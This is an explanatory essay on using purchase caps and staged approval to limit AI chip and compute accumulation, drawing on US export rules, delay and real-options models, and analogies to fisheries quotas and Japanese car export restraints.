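# Purchase Caps and Staged Approval as Limits on AI Compute and Data

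## What are procurement caps and staged approval?

Procurement caps and staged approval are two ways to limit how quickly someone accumulates a resource. A procurement cap limits how much of the resource a buyer, a country or a whole market may acquire in a given period. Staged approval divides a large acquisition into parts, each of which needs its own permission. Governments have used one or the other on fish, imported cars, medicines, hospitals and weapons. Since 2025 the United States has written quantity limits and case-by-case licences into its export rules for AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200.

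AI developers need these chips in very large numbers because the biggest models must be trained on large clusters of chips working together. During training, a developer feeds a model large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued a worldwide chip-export rule called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule started from the observation that leading developers had increased the computing power and data behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade.

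"Compute" is the usual word for this processing capacity, whether the user owns the chips or rents them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives the standard case for regulating it ahead of data or algorithms. Compute is detectable because training needs physical facilities that draw a lot of power, excludable because a state can withhold advanced chips, and quantifiable because two parties can agree on a figure for operations per second.

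### The two tools and their neighbours

A procurement cap fixes in advance how much a company can buy in a given period, while staged approval leaves the quantity open and lets an official refuse further purchases along the way. Suppose a company wants 60,000 chips. Under a cap of 20,000 a year, it buys 20,000 now without having to say what they are for, and reaches 60,000 in the third year. Under staged approval, it might apply for the same chips in three tranches of 20,000 and have to pass a review, called a gate, before the second and the third. It could have all 60,000 within the year if it passes both gates quickly, but it stops at 20,000 if it fails the first.

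Most real schemes combine caps and staged approval through a size threshold, above which a purchase needs permission or stricter review. BIS's 2025 framework let a buyer in most countries import a small amount of compute each year without a licence. Above that amount, officials were to weigh the sensitivity of the destination, the quantity of compute and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

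A cap has no effect if it is set above what the buyer would have acquired anyway.

A ban is a cap of zero, but in practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Export officials often work with a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips bound for China from that presumption to case-by-case review. It limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States, so a near-ban became a cap. The rule also includes a limited form of staged approval. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must check a sample against the specifications in the licence application, but it does not review what the buyer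 did with the previous shipment.

A tax raises the price but leaves the quantity to the buyer, so a rich buyer in a hurry can pay it and keep buying, while a cap sets a quantity that no buyer can lawfully exceed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes how the H200 was subject to both the 50% quantity limit and a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China.

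Purchase caps are easier to confuse with limits on training runs, since both restrict compute. A purchase cap limits how fast a buyer can compute, while a training-run limit applies to the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in one run. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and some treaty proposals would have the hardware halt a run at a set total. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second in theory, so 1,000 of them would need about 117 days to reach 10^25, and 10,000 would need about 12. Real runs take longer because they fall well short of that maximum speed. Neither limit can replace the other, because the owner of a small cluster can eventually pass the EU threshold, and the owner of a huge cluster can stay under it indefinitely by doing many smaller runs.

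### What every scheme has to settle

The designer of a cap has to decide what to count and when to count it. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports US licence data in which companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 chips, and the data listed the largest of the approved orders as not shipped. The total counted toward a cap would therefore have varied widely depending on whether it covered applications, approvals or deliveries.

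A cap can limit what a buyer purchases each calendar year or what it holds at one time, known as the installed base. An annual cap resets each January, so it slows growth but never stops it. The licence-free allowance in the 2025 framework was about 1,700 high-end chips per buyer per year, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so a buyer who used it in full for five years would have acquired about 8,500. A cap on the installed base limits the total, but enforcing it requires an inventory of existing holdings that nobody yet has, while a cap on new purchases requires little more than sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but, in a search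 confined to large sites, found the buildings that house only about 15%.

The limit can also be a ratio rather than a fixed number. Under the 50% rule for the H200, Nvidia can sell one more chip in China for every two more it sells in the US.

A scheme also has to say whom it limits:

- A cap per buyer is the simplest to write, but the total then depends on how many buyers there are. The licences in Mathur's account allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent about 75,000 Nvidia chips each; ten buyers on those terms could take 750,000 between them. It also needs a rule on subsidiaries, and the American rules deal with this by looking to the headquarters of the ultimate parent company.
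- A cap per country fixes the national total and leaves the companies inside to compete for it. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) likened the framework's country quotas to wartime rationing and warned clients that they were now in a race with other importers for the available share.
- A cap on the whole market would limit production itself. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include caps on chip production. Only a limit of this kind stops the seller from offering one customer the chips that it may not sell to another.

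More than one authority may have to approve each application. When two governments can each refuse, the lower of their limits applies. By August 2026, a Chinese company buying an H200 needed an American export licence and then a Chinese import licence, which Beijing granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, somewhat above the figure in the later licence data, and noted that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

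Finally, the scheme needs rules for what happens at the limit and penalties for breaching it. Under the 2025 framework, Perkins Coie explains, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have presumed approval for a middle-tier country until the country had used up its quota, and refused every licence application after that. For breaches, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that formally rescinded the never-enforced 2025 framework, threatens future export restrictions on data centres that carry on without a licence. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system, and BIS may add foreign companies that take part to its Entity List, a register of parties restricted from receiving US goods. Most of these penalties work by cutting off later supply, so they should weigh heavily on a buyer that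 still needs more chips and much less on one that already has what it wants.

### How buyers acquire compute and data

A company can ordinarily get compute in three ways. It can buy chips, which usually arrive already mounted in servers. It can lease servers for a fixed term from a finance or equipment company, which remains the owner. Or it can rent time on a cloud provider's hardware. American lawyers call this third option remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips.

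Few companies supply AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design the chips at issue in the American rules but don't manufacture them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. With so few firms at each step, a government or group of governments could in principle count chips as they leave the factory, which is far easier than looking for them afterwards.

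A buyer can get around a cap that counts only purchases by renting compute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips seemed for some years to be free to rent time on them in South-East Asia. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 therefore counts rented capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, or in other places on the American arms-embargo list, access to more than a set amount of compute. The limit covers the combined compute of linked data centres as well as that of a single one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked sites as ones that a network joins into a single pooled resource, so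 dividing one cluster between two buildings does not avoid the limit.

Developers copy data from the public web, license it from publishers and other owners, collect it from their users, pay people to write or label it, and generate it with existing models. Only some of these are purchases. Unlike a chip, a data set can also serve any number of users at once, so data cannot be counted in the way that makes caps on compute plausible.

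### Chips, TPP, megawatts and money

The obvious unit for a purchase cap is the chip, because customs officers and a seller's accountants can count chips. But a chip count doesn't reliably measure computing power, since one chip may do several times the work of another. A manufacturer can also put two processors in one package and call the result a single chip.

American export law deals with this through total processing performance, or TPP. The TPP of a chip is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number that it handles. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

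989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, so a seller can't change the result by quoting a different precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over all the chips counted together, and dividing a limit by one chip's TPP gives the number of chips allowed. The 2025 framework gave each middle-tier country 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which is about a quarter of one per cent of Epoch AI's world total. The yearly allowance per buyer was 26.9 million TPP, or 1,700 H100s. The remote-access threshold of November 2026 is 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750, which it takes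 from TechCrunch.

The effect of these limits as chips improve depends on whether they are set in TPP or in number of chips. If the limit stays at L TPP and each chip has a TPP of t, the buyer may have L ÷ t chips, so the number of chips allowed falls as t grows. If the limit stays at N chips, the total compute allowed is N × t, which rises with t. The table shows the results for an H100, a chip at the 21,000 TPP ceiling that BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026, and two hypothetical successors.

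| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within 790 million TPP | Chips within 12 million TPP | Compute within a limit of 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | about 49,900 | 758 | 0.79 billion TPP |
| Chip at the January 2026 ceiling | 21,000 | about 37,600 | 571 | 1.05 billion TPP |
| Hypothetical chip, twice an H100 | 31,648 | about 25,000 | 379 | 1.58 billion TPP |
| Hypothetical chip, four times an H100 | 63,296 | about 12,500 | 189 | 3.16 billion TPP |

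A regulator who wants to hold compute steady should therefore write the limit in TPP. A limit on the number of chips loosens with each new generation and gives buyers a reason to fill their allowance with the most powerful chips they can get. But a fixed TPP limit may still tighten relative to what a developer wants. According to Ansari, training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months. If a developer started at its cap and its needs grew at that rate, the cap would cover a sixteenth of those needs after two years. Any fixed limit needs a schedule for revising it, and choosing the schedule is as much a policy decision as choosing the limit.

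TPP is also an incomplete measure. It is a theoretical maximum for arithmetic and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster trains a large model. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but is better for many AI tasks because it has more and faster memory. BIS seems to have recognized the problem. Its January 2026 rule adds a ceiling on memory bandwidth and requires applicants to report the chip's interconnect bandwidth and peak power consumption.

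A limit in megawatts applies to a site's power use rather than to its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt each, so the 790 million TPP quota would be a load of about 50 megawatts. Utilities already meter power, and a limit on it covers owned, leased and rented chips alike. But a meter reading can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, as Ansari points out, and chips that do more work per watt loosen a limit in megawatts just as faster chips loosen a limit on the number of chips. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, but the 758 chips of the remote-access threshold would draw well under one, so whoever enforces that threshold will have to depend on customer records.

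The last option is to set the cap in money, and it is probably the weakest. Companies keep audited accounts, so spending is easy to check. But prices move with scarcity, discounts and tariffs, and a budget for "AI infrastructure" also covers buildings, cooling and cable. Nvidia, for example, disclosed $2.4 billion of sales to Chinese customers from its licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It did not disclose how much came from the H200, so an outsider cannot calculate the number of chips from the revenue, let alone the amount of compute.

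## How does approval in stages slow a build-up?

Staged approval slows a buyer by requiring a review before each batch of purchases, and a bad review can end the build-up early. The delay depends on what officials review, how long they take, and whether the buyer may place its next order while it waits.

### Staging by size and staging by time

A government can stage approval by order size or over time. If it stages by size, larger orders face stricter review, but a buyer that passes can receive the whole order at once. If it stages over time, the buyer receives one tranche, and officials wait to see the results before deciding on the next.

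In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted a worldwide rule under which larger chip installations would have faced stricter approval requirements. Alper and Nellis, who reported on the draft for Reuters that March, wrote that even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence unless the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient ran software that stopped anyone linking them into a cluster. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed its government to give assurances to the US government. For up to 200,000, American export officials might also have visited the site. For 200,000 or more, Washington was considering requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centres. The department withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026),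 so these requirements have not been tested in practice.

A buyer can avoid staging by size by placing several orders that each fall just under a threshold. A rule can prevent this by counting what the buyer already has. According to Capital Brief's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the top step of the draft applied once one company owned more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a single country. Counting past purchases makes staging by size somewhat like staging by time, because a company that grows steadily meets a stricter review at each step.

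American dealings with the Gulf states come closer to staging by time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that both had to meet security and reporting requirements, whose details stayed confidential. Humain announced plans the same day to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). The approval covered about 6% of that total, although some of those chips were for sites in the United States and would not need an export licence.

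Governments may lift staged limits for political reasons, as G42's later experience suggests. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into the same export category as European countries, South Korea and India, and G42 could then buy chips freely for at least nine months. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* attributes the change to Emirati military help and years of lobbying. Nothing in the article suggests that the decision depended on how G42 had used its first chips.

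The American deal with Qatar has a total and an end date but no published tranches. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance. Officials could presumably hold back later shipments if they found a breach, but the announcement doesn't commit them to a decision at any particular point, whereas a gate would stop shipments until someone approved more.

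### What officials can check at a gate

Before approving the next tranche, officials can check how the buyer used the previous one, which in practice means checking who had access to the chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 already makes exporters collect some of this evidence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter should hold records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, and must treat missing information as a red flag to resolve before shipping. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a data centre needs a new authorization if it later gives a Chinese-headquartered company more computing power than the threshold allows.

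They can also inspect security against server theft and against outsiders logging in. The Qatari deal covers both. The laboratory test for H200s bound for China is easier to run than either check, but it examines only the chips.

A government worried about AI itself could make the second tranche depend on safety tests of the model the developer trained on the first. None of the American deals described here, as announced, includes such a condition. Testing would also be slow, since the developer has to finish training a model before anyone can test it.

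Before approving the next tranche, officials can also check whether the site has enough electricity to run it. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about one kilowatt per H100, 100,000 chips need about 100 megawatts. This check puts little burden on an honest buyer, because chips without power would sit idle anyway. It mainly stops buyers from stockpiling chips before a limit tightens.

### How much delay the reviews add

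Let L be the lead time, from order to delivery. Let R be the review time, from the delivery of one tranche to the decision on the next, including any period of use that officials want to observe. Let I be the interval at which the buyer had planned to receive its tranches. Suppose the buyer may not order a tranche until it has passed the gate. Each delivery then starts a review of R months, and the order that follows takes another L months to arrive. Successive tranches are at least R + L months apart, where the buyer had planned on I, so each gate adds:

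delay = max(0, R + L − I)

The "max" means that the delay is zero whenever R + L is shorter than the interval the buyer had planned anyway.

Suppose a buyer wants 300,000 chips in three equal tranches, with a lead time of six months and a planned interval of six months between orders. Without gates, it orders in months 0, 6 and 12 and receives the chips in months 6, 12 and 18. With gates, each new order must wait for a three-month review that starts when the previous tranche arrives. The first tranche still arrives in month 6, but the first review ends in month 9, so the second tranche arrives in month 15. The second review ends in month 18, and the third tranche arrives in month 24. Each gate adds three months, which is the review time plus the lead time minus the planned interval (3 + 6 − 6).

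Staged approval can cause no delay if the buyer may order early and needs permission only for delivery, because the factory makes the second tranche while officials review the first. For example, if the review ends in month 9 and the chips are not ready until month 12, the review does not delay delivery. Requiring approval only for delivery adds a delay of max(0, R − I), where R is the length of the review and I is the planned interval, so delivery is late only if the review takes longer than the interval.

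The table compares several versions. A chip-month is one chip available for one month.

| Rule | Second tranche arrives | Third tranche arrives | Chip-months available by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | month 12 | month 18 | 3.6 million |
| Gate on delivery, 3-month review | month 12 | month 18 | 3.6 million |
| Gate on ordering, 3-month review | month 15 | month 24 | 2.7 million |
| Gate on delivery, 9-month review | month 15 | month 24 | 2.7 million |
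| Gate on ordering, 6-month review | month 18 | month 30 | 2.4 million |
| Gate on ordering, 9-month review | month 21 | month 36 | 2.1 million |

A review could realistically take six months. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, an Nvidia spokesman told the New York Times that the review of its H200 sales took more than six months. That review covered new licences under a new policy, so a repeat review of a familiar buyer might be faster. But an approval stage that depended on safety tests could easily take nine months, most of it spent on training and testing the model rather than on paperwork.

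When a buyer needs approval before ordering each tranche, much of the delay comes from the lead time, which the supplier can shorten. If Nvidia could deliver chips from stock in one month, the three-month review would fit within the six-month interval and there would be no delay. To slow purchases, a regulator therefore has to monitor the supplier's stock as well as the buyer's orders, or set a minimum interval between tranches.

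Tranche size also limits the speed of a build-up, because under a gate on ordering a buyer can acquire at most one tranche every R + L months. In the example, that is 100,000 chips every nine months, or about 11,100 a month, compared with the planned 16,700. Halving the tranche would halve this maximum rate. The gate therefore caps the rate of purchase even if every buyer passes every review, and the delay grows with each tranche. A build-up in ten tranches would end in month 87 instead of month 60.

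Delay costs the buyer money. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values the computing lost while data centres wait for electricity at the number of chips, times the hours they stand idle, times the hourly rent they could have earned. The buyer in the example loses 900,000 chip-months over two years to the three-month review, worth about $1.3 billion at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This estimate is roughly right for a buyer that has paid for chips and can't take delivery. It overstates the loss if approval is required before ordering, because the buyer still has its money and can spend it on something else.

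All these figures assume that the buyer always passes. Suppose instead that it has a 0.8 chance of passing each gate and that one failure ends the programme. Expected deliveries are then:

100,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 244,000 chips

A buyer has a 64% chance of getting all 300,000 chips, a 16% chance of stopping at 200,000 and a 20% chance of stopping at 100,000, for an average of 244,000. A flat cap of 244,000 would give the same average, so the gate's advantage is that it withholds further chips from buyers that have misused their earlier ones or secured them badly. If the reviews can't tell those buyers from the others, the gate only delays purchases and refuses some buyers at random. Weapons buying and hospital investment have long records of how often officials refuse in practice.

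### The value of being able to stop

A buyer may itself benefit from buying in stages. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) compares an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset later at a set price. This approach became known as real-options theory.

In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will go to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected profit from building now is $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the opportunity is worth $386 today, even though the firm loses the first year's sales. The extra $86 comes from not owning the factory when the price falls. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit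 of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

The same reasoning applies to a second tranche of chips. Suppose it costs $6 billion and will return either $12 billion or $2 billion, with equal chances, and that the buyer will learn which from its experience with the first tranche. Leaving out interest and any revenue lost by waiting, the two choices are worth, in billions of dollars:

commit now: (12 + 2) ÷ 2 − 6 = 1

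decide after learning: (12 − 6) ÷ 2 = 3

In the second calculation the bad case contributes nothing, because the buyer doesn't buy. The right to stop is worth $2 billion.

Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, sets out three conditions for this sort of option to have value: the future must be uncertain, the investor must be unable to fully undo the investment, and the investor must be able to wait. AI purchases plainly meet the first condition. They meet the second less clearly, because buyers can resell chips or rent them out. Pindyck points out, though, that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price, and the building around the chips is harder still to put to another use. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) warns that investors may finance a data centre over many years on assumptions about chips that go out of date much sooner, and compares this to the overbuilding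 of telecom fibre in the early 2000s. Stopping therefore saves the most money before construction of the next site begins. A gate that applies only to chip deliveries may come after the buyer has spent much of its budget on buildings and power.

### When competition removes the gain from waiting

Waiting is less attractive if a rival can use the time. If the rival buys at once and its lead cuts the buyer's good return from $12 billion to $8 billion, waiting is worth ($8 billion − $6 billion) ÷ 2 = $1 billion, the same as committing now. If the lead cuts that return below $8 billion, the buyer should commit now and accept the risk of a bad result.

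In *Option Exercise Games* (2002), the finance economist Steven Grenadier modeled this problem for several competing firms. In the standard theory, where each firm decides alone, firms wait until a project's expected value is well above its cost. In Grenadier's model, each firm considers its rivals' plans, which reduces the value of waiting so much that firms invest when expected profit is barely above zero.

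There is some evidence that real firms behave this way. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2006), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, examined 1,214 property developments in Vancouver. When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, developers were 13% less likely to go ahead, about the same effect as a 9% fall in property prices. But having more potential competitors near a site cancelled the delay caused by project-specific risks. AI companies are fewer and far larger than property developers, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in the chip market.

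Weeds shows why a race need not remove the gain from waiting. Each firm will try to go first if the leader keeps its advantage after the follower invests, or if the leader's move deters the follower. But if the follower can respond quickly and wipe out the lead, going first gains little, and both may prefer to wait. Weeds compares this to a long-distance race in which the runners stay in a pack for most of the way, since anyone who sprints early will only make the others speed up too.

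Rivals can also learn from each other. Grenadier (1999), in *Information Revelation through Option Exercise*, gives the example of a company that drills an exploratory oil well and so reveals some of what it knows to other companies. A developer that builds a huge cluster may likewise show its competitors whether more compute still produces better models, without their having to pay for the chips. This gives developers a reason to let someone else go first. Whether waiting is the better choice in AI depends on whether a developer with more compute gains a lasting lead or one that others can match within months.

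The danger of a disaster may slow such a race less than one would expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies these models to the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It describes a "cancellation effect", in which the risk of disaster does not halt a race that has already begun. A company can avoid the loss from an ordinary bad investment by skipping it, but if the race ends in a general catastrophe, a company that stayed out suffers with everyone else. This result comes from a model without supporting data, but it suggests that fear of an accident won't by itself lead companies to buy in stages.

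### Voluntary gates and imposed gates

Suppose two companies each face the decision in the chip example, and that if one commits while the other waits, the lead moves $6 billion of the good return to the company that commits. That company then stands to get $18 billion and the other $6 billion, instead of $12 billion each. The table gives one company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival waits | Rival commits now |
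|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company commits now | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company makes $1 billion more by committing now. The same is true for the rival, so both commit and earn $1 billion each, although each would have earned $3 billion if both had waited. A voluntary gate is therefore unlikely to last, even if both companies sincerely want one. If a government imposes the gate on both, neither has to fear that the other will move first, and each earns $3 billion. A company that is gated alone earns nothing on average while its rival earns $4 billion, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the rule or look for a way around it.

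If the lead were worth less than $4 billion, each company would do better to wait, whatever the other did. Both would then buy in stages voluntarily, and an official gate would barely slow them. An official gate therefore makes the most difference where a lead is most valuable, which is also where companies will resist it hardest.

Even a company that is willing to wait may object to officials deciding whether it gets the next tranche. The company wants to stop only when the next tranche would lose money, but an official may want to block a very profitable one because the first tranche produced a dangerous model or ended up in the wrong hands. The $3 billion in the table assumes that the company makes the final decision. If officials can refuse the second tranche even when the good return is available, the company's expected profit falls, and if the chance of refusal is high enough, it would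 prefer to race.

Reviews also have to take about the same time in each country. Suppose two governments both require approval before each order, but one takes three months to review an order and the other takes six. With the lead time used above, the company under the faster regime gets its second tranche in month 15 and its third in month 24, while its rival gets them in months 18 and 30. The gap grows from three months to six, and the slower government will come under pressure to shorten its reviews.

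## What happened when other markets capped quantities?

A government that knew exactly what a restriction would cost could get the same result with a cap or a tax, but in practice it has to guess. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out which tool does better when the guess may be wrong. Fisheries, car imports and controlled medicines show problems that the model leaves out, such as buyers who race to buy before the cap is reached, sellers who change the product, and officials who set the limit too high.

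### When a cap does better than a tax

A government can't be sure what quantity a tax will produce or how much it will cost to meet a cap. Weitzman's comparison of the two depends on how fast costs and benefits change as the quantity moves away from the target.

He counts the regulated thing as something desirable, so in a case of air pollution he measures clean air. For compute, the equivalent would be the number of chips that companies do without. Let c be how steeply the cost of giving up one more unit rises, b how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls, and σ the typical error in the government's estimate of that cost. The average advantage of a tax over a cap is then:

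σ² ÷ 2c − bσ² ÷ 2c²

The first term is the gain from flexibility, since companies facing a tax cut back more when doing so turns out to be cheap and less when it turns out to be expensive. The second term is the harm from missing the target. The cap is better than the tax if b is larger than c.

Suppose each additional thousand chips forgone costs $2 million more than the previous thousand and brings $6 million less benefit, and the government's cost estimate is typically off by $10 million per thousand chips. Under a tax, companies miss the target by about 5,000 chips. The tax's flexibility saves $25 million on average, but missing the target costs $75 million, so a cap is better by $50 million. If the benefit fell by only $1 million per thousand, missing the target would cost $12.5 million, and the tax would be better by $12.5 million.

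The case for a cap is therefore strongest where harm rises suddenly at some level. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If AI became much more dangerous once a developer had enough compute to train a particular kind of system, a cap near that amount would make sense. If each extra chip added about the same small risk, a tax would probably do better. People who disagree about AI risk disagree about how harm rises with compute, and Weitzman's formula can't resolve that disagreement.

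A tax also compares better with a cap when there are many companies with unrelated costs, because their deviations from the target partly cancel out and the total stays closer to it. With four such companies in the example, the loss from missing the target falls from $75 million to about $19 million, making the tax about $6 million better than the cap. The largest buyers of AI chips use similar technology and depend on the same few suppliers, so their costs probably move together. If so, they count almost as a single company in Weitzman's formula, and the tax loses most of this advantage.

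### Fisheries: a total limit without shares

Under the older American system, officials set a total catch for the year and closed the season when the fleet reached it. No boat had a guaranteed share, so each crew tried to catch as much as it could before the closure. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith explain in *Slowing the race to fish* that an industry-wide limit can leave fish for the future and still make this race worse. Owners buy larger boats and stronger engines than they need, crews take more risks, and the fish arrive in a glut and are frozen or canned instead of sold fresh.

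The best-known example is Pacific halibut off Alaska. By the early 1990s the season had shrunk to a few openings of about a day each. Crews fished through the night and in bad weather, because a boat that stayed in port could lose much of the year's income. In 1995 the fishery moved to individual quotas, and the season then lasted about eight months.

Individual quotas of this kind are called catch shares. Officials still set the total, but they divide it among vessels, people or groups, and each holder decides when to fish. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested whether catch shares end the race. They matched American catch-share fisheries with similar fisheries without them and compared how the timing of the catch shifted in each pair. They needed this comparison because weather, fuel prices or demand could have lengthened seasons in both kinds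 of fishery.

Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* reports that across 39 fisheries, boats with shares took on average about one extra month to land 80% of the catch. The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for cheaper species caught by crews who also held quotas for more valuable fish. These crews may have hurried through the cheaper species to leave time for the others. Some other fisheries changed little because earlier rules had already spread out their catch.

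Before-and-after figures look more dramatic. *North Americas Net Gains*, published by EDF, an environmental group that campaigns for catch shares, covers 15 American and Canadian fisheries. Their average season shrank from 84 days five years before catch shares began to 63 days one year before, then grew to 245 days by five years after. These figures have no comparison group, so the matched study is the better guide to how much the shares themselves achieved.

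For AI chips, a national quota without individual shares would lead to the same race. Under the country quotas of the 2025 framework, a company that needed 10,000 chips the following year would have had good reason to order them early, and to order more than it needed, in case a rival used up the quota first. The cap could then bring purchases forward even while reducing the eventual total. If each importer had its own share, it would lose nothing by waiting.

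Dividing the total among companies also creates problems. If officials base shares on past purchases, companies will buy more in the years used to set the shares. Equal shares per company encourage owners to set up more companies. Critics of catch shares also object that a few large firms may accumulate the quotas and leave small fishing communities with nothing. Birkenbach notes that some programmes include rules against such concentration.

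Tradable shares can help a fishery because it usually matters little which boat catches a given fish. With AI compute, the identity of the company or state that holds a large cluster may matter a great deal. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed quotas can do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A regulator worried most about a few very large clusters should therefore be wary of letting the richest developers buy everyone else's allowance.

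Catch shares also remove only one reason to hurry, the risk that others will use up the allowance first. A halibut caught in October is as good as one caught in March, so a crew with a secure quota can wait for calm weather and a good price. An AI developer with a secure share of chips may still want them at once for fear that a rival will train a better model first. The fisheries evidence supports dividing a cap into shares to prevent a rush for the allowance, but it doesn't suggest that this would also slow the competition to build AI.

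### Japanese cars: a limit on units

On 1 May 1981 the Japanese government announced that it would limit car exports to the United States, where carmakers had laid off large numbers of workers and Congress was considering import quotas. The limit was 1.68 million cars for the year from April 1981. Allowances for utility vehicles and for Puerto Rico brought the total to 1,832,500. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, divided the exports among the manufacturers, so they did not have to race one another to export cars before the limit was reached. But because the limit was on the number of vehicles, a luxury car used up no more of it than a basic one.

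Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, explains why the export restraint favoured more expensive cars. Suppose a basic model costs $5,000 and a luxury model costs $10,000, and scarcity lets the seller add $1,000 to either. The basic model's price rises by 20% and the luxury model's by only 10%, so the luxury model becomes relatively cheaper and buyers shift towards it. A 10% tariff would add $500 to the basic model and $1,000 to the luxury model, leaving their relative price unchanged.

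To measure the shift, Feenstra collected prices and features for 22 Japanese models. He estimated how much features such as weight, horsepower and air conditioning contributed to a car's price, so that he could separate better equipment from a plain price increase. Between 1980 and 1981, the average price of the imports rose by 19.8%, while that of American small cars rose by 11.4%. He took the American rise as ordinary inflation and attributed the remaining 8.4 percentage points to the restraint. Better equipment explained 5.3 of those points, or about two-thirds, and the other 3.1 were a price increase for which buyers got nothing extra.

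Sales of the Toyota Cressida and the Datsun 810 Maxima, two of the most expensive models, grew faster than those of any other established model in 1981, despite steep price increases. The Cressida had become heavier and more powerful, and the Maxima now came with air conditioning and automatic transmission as standard.

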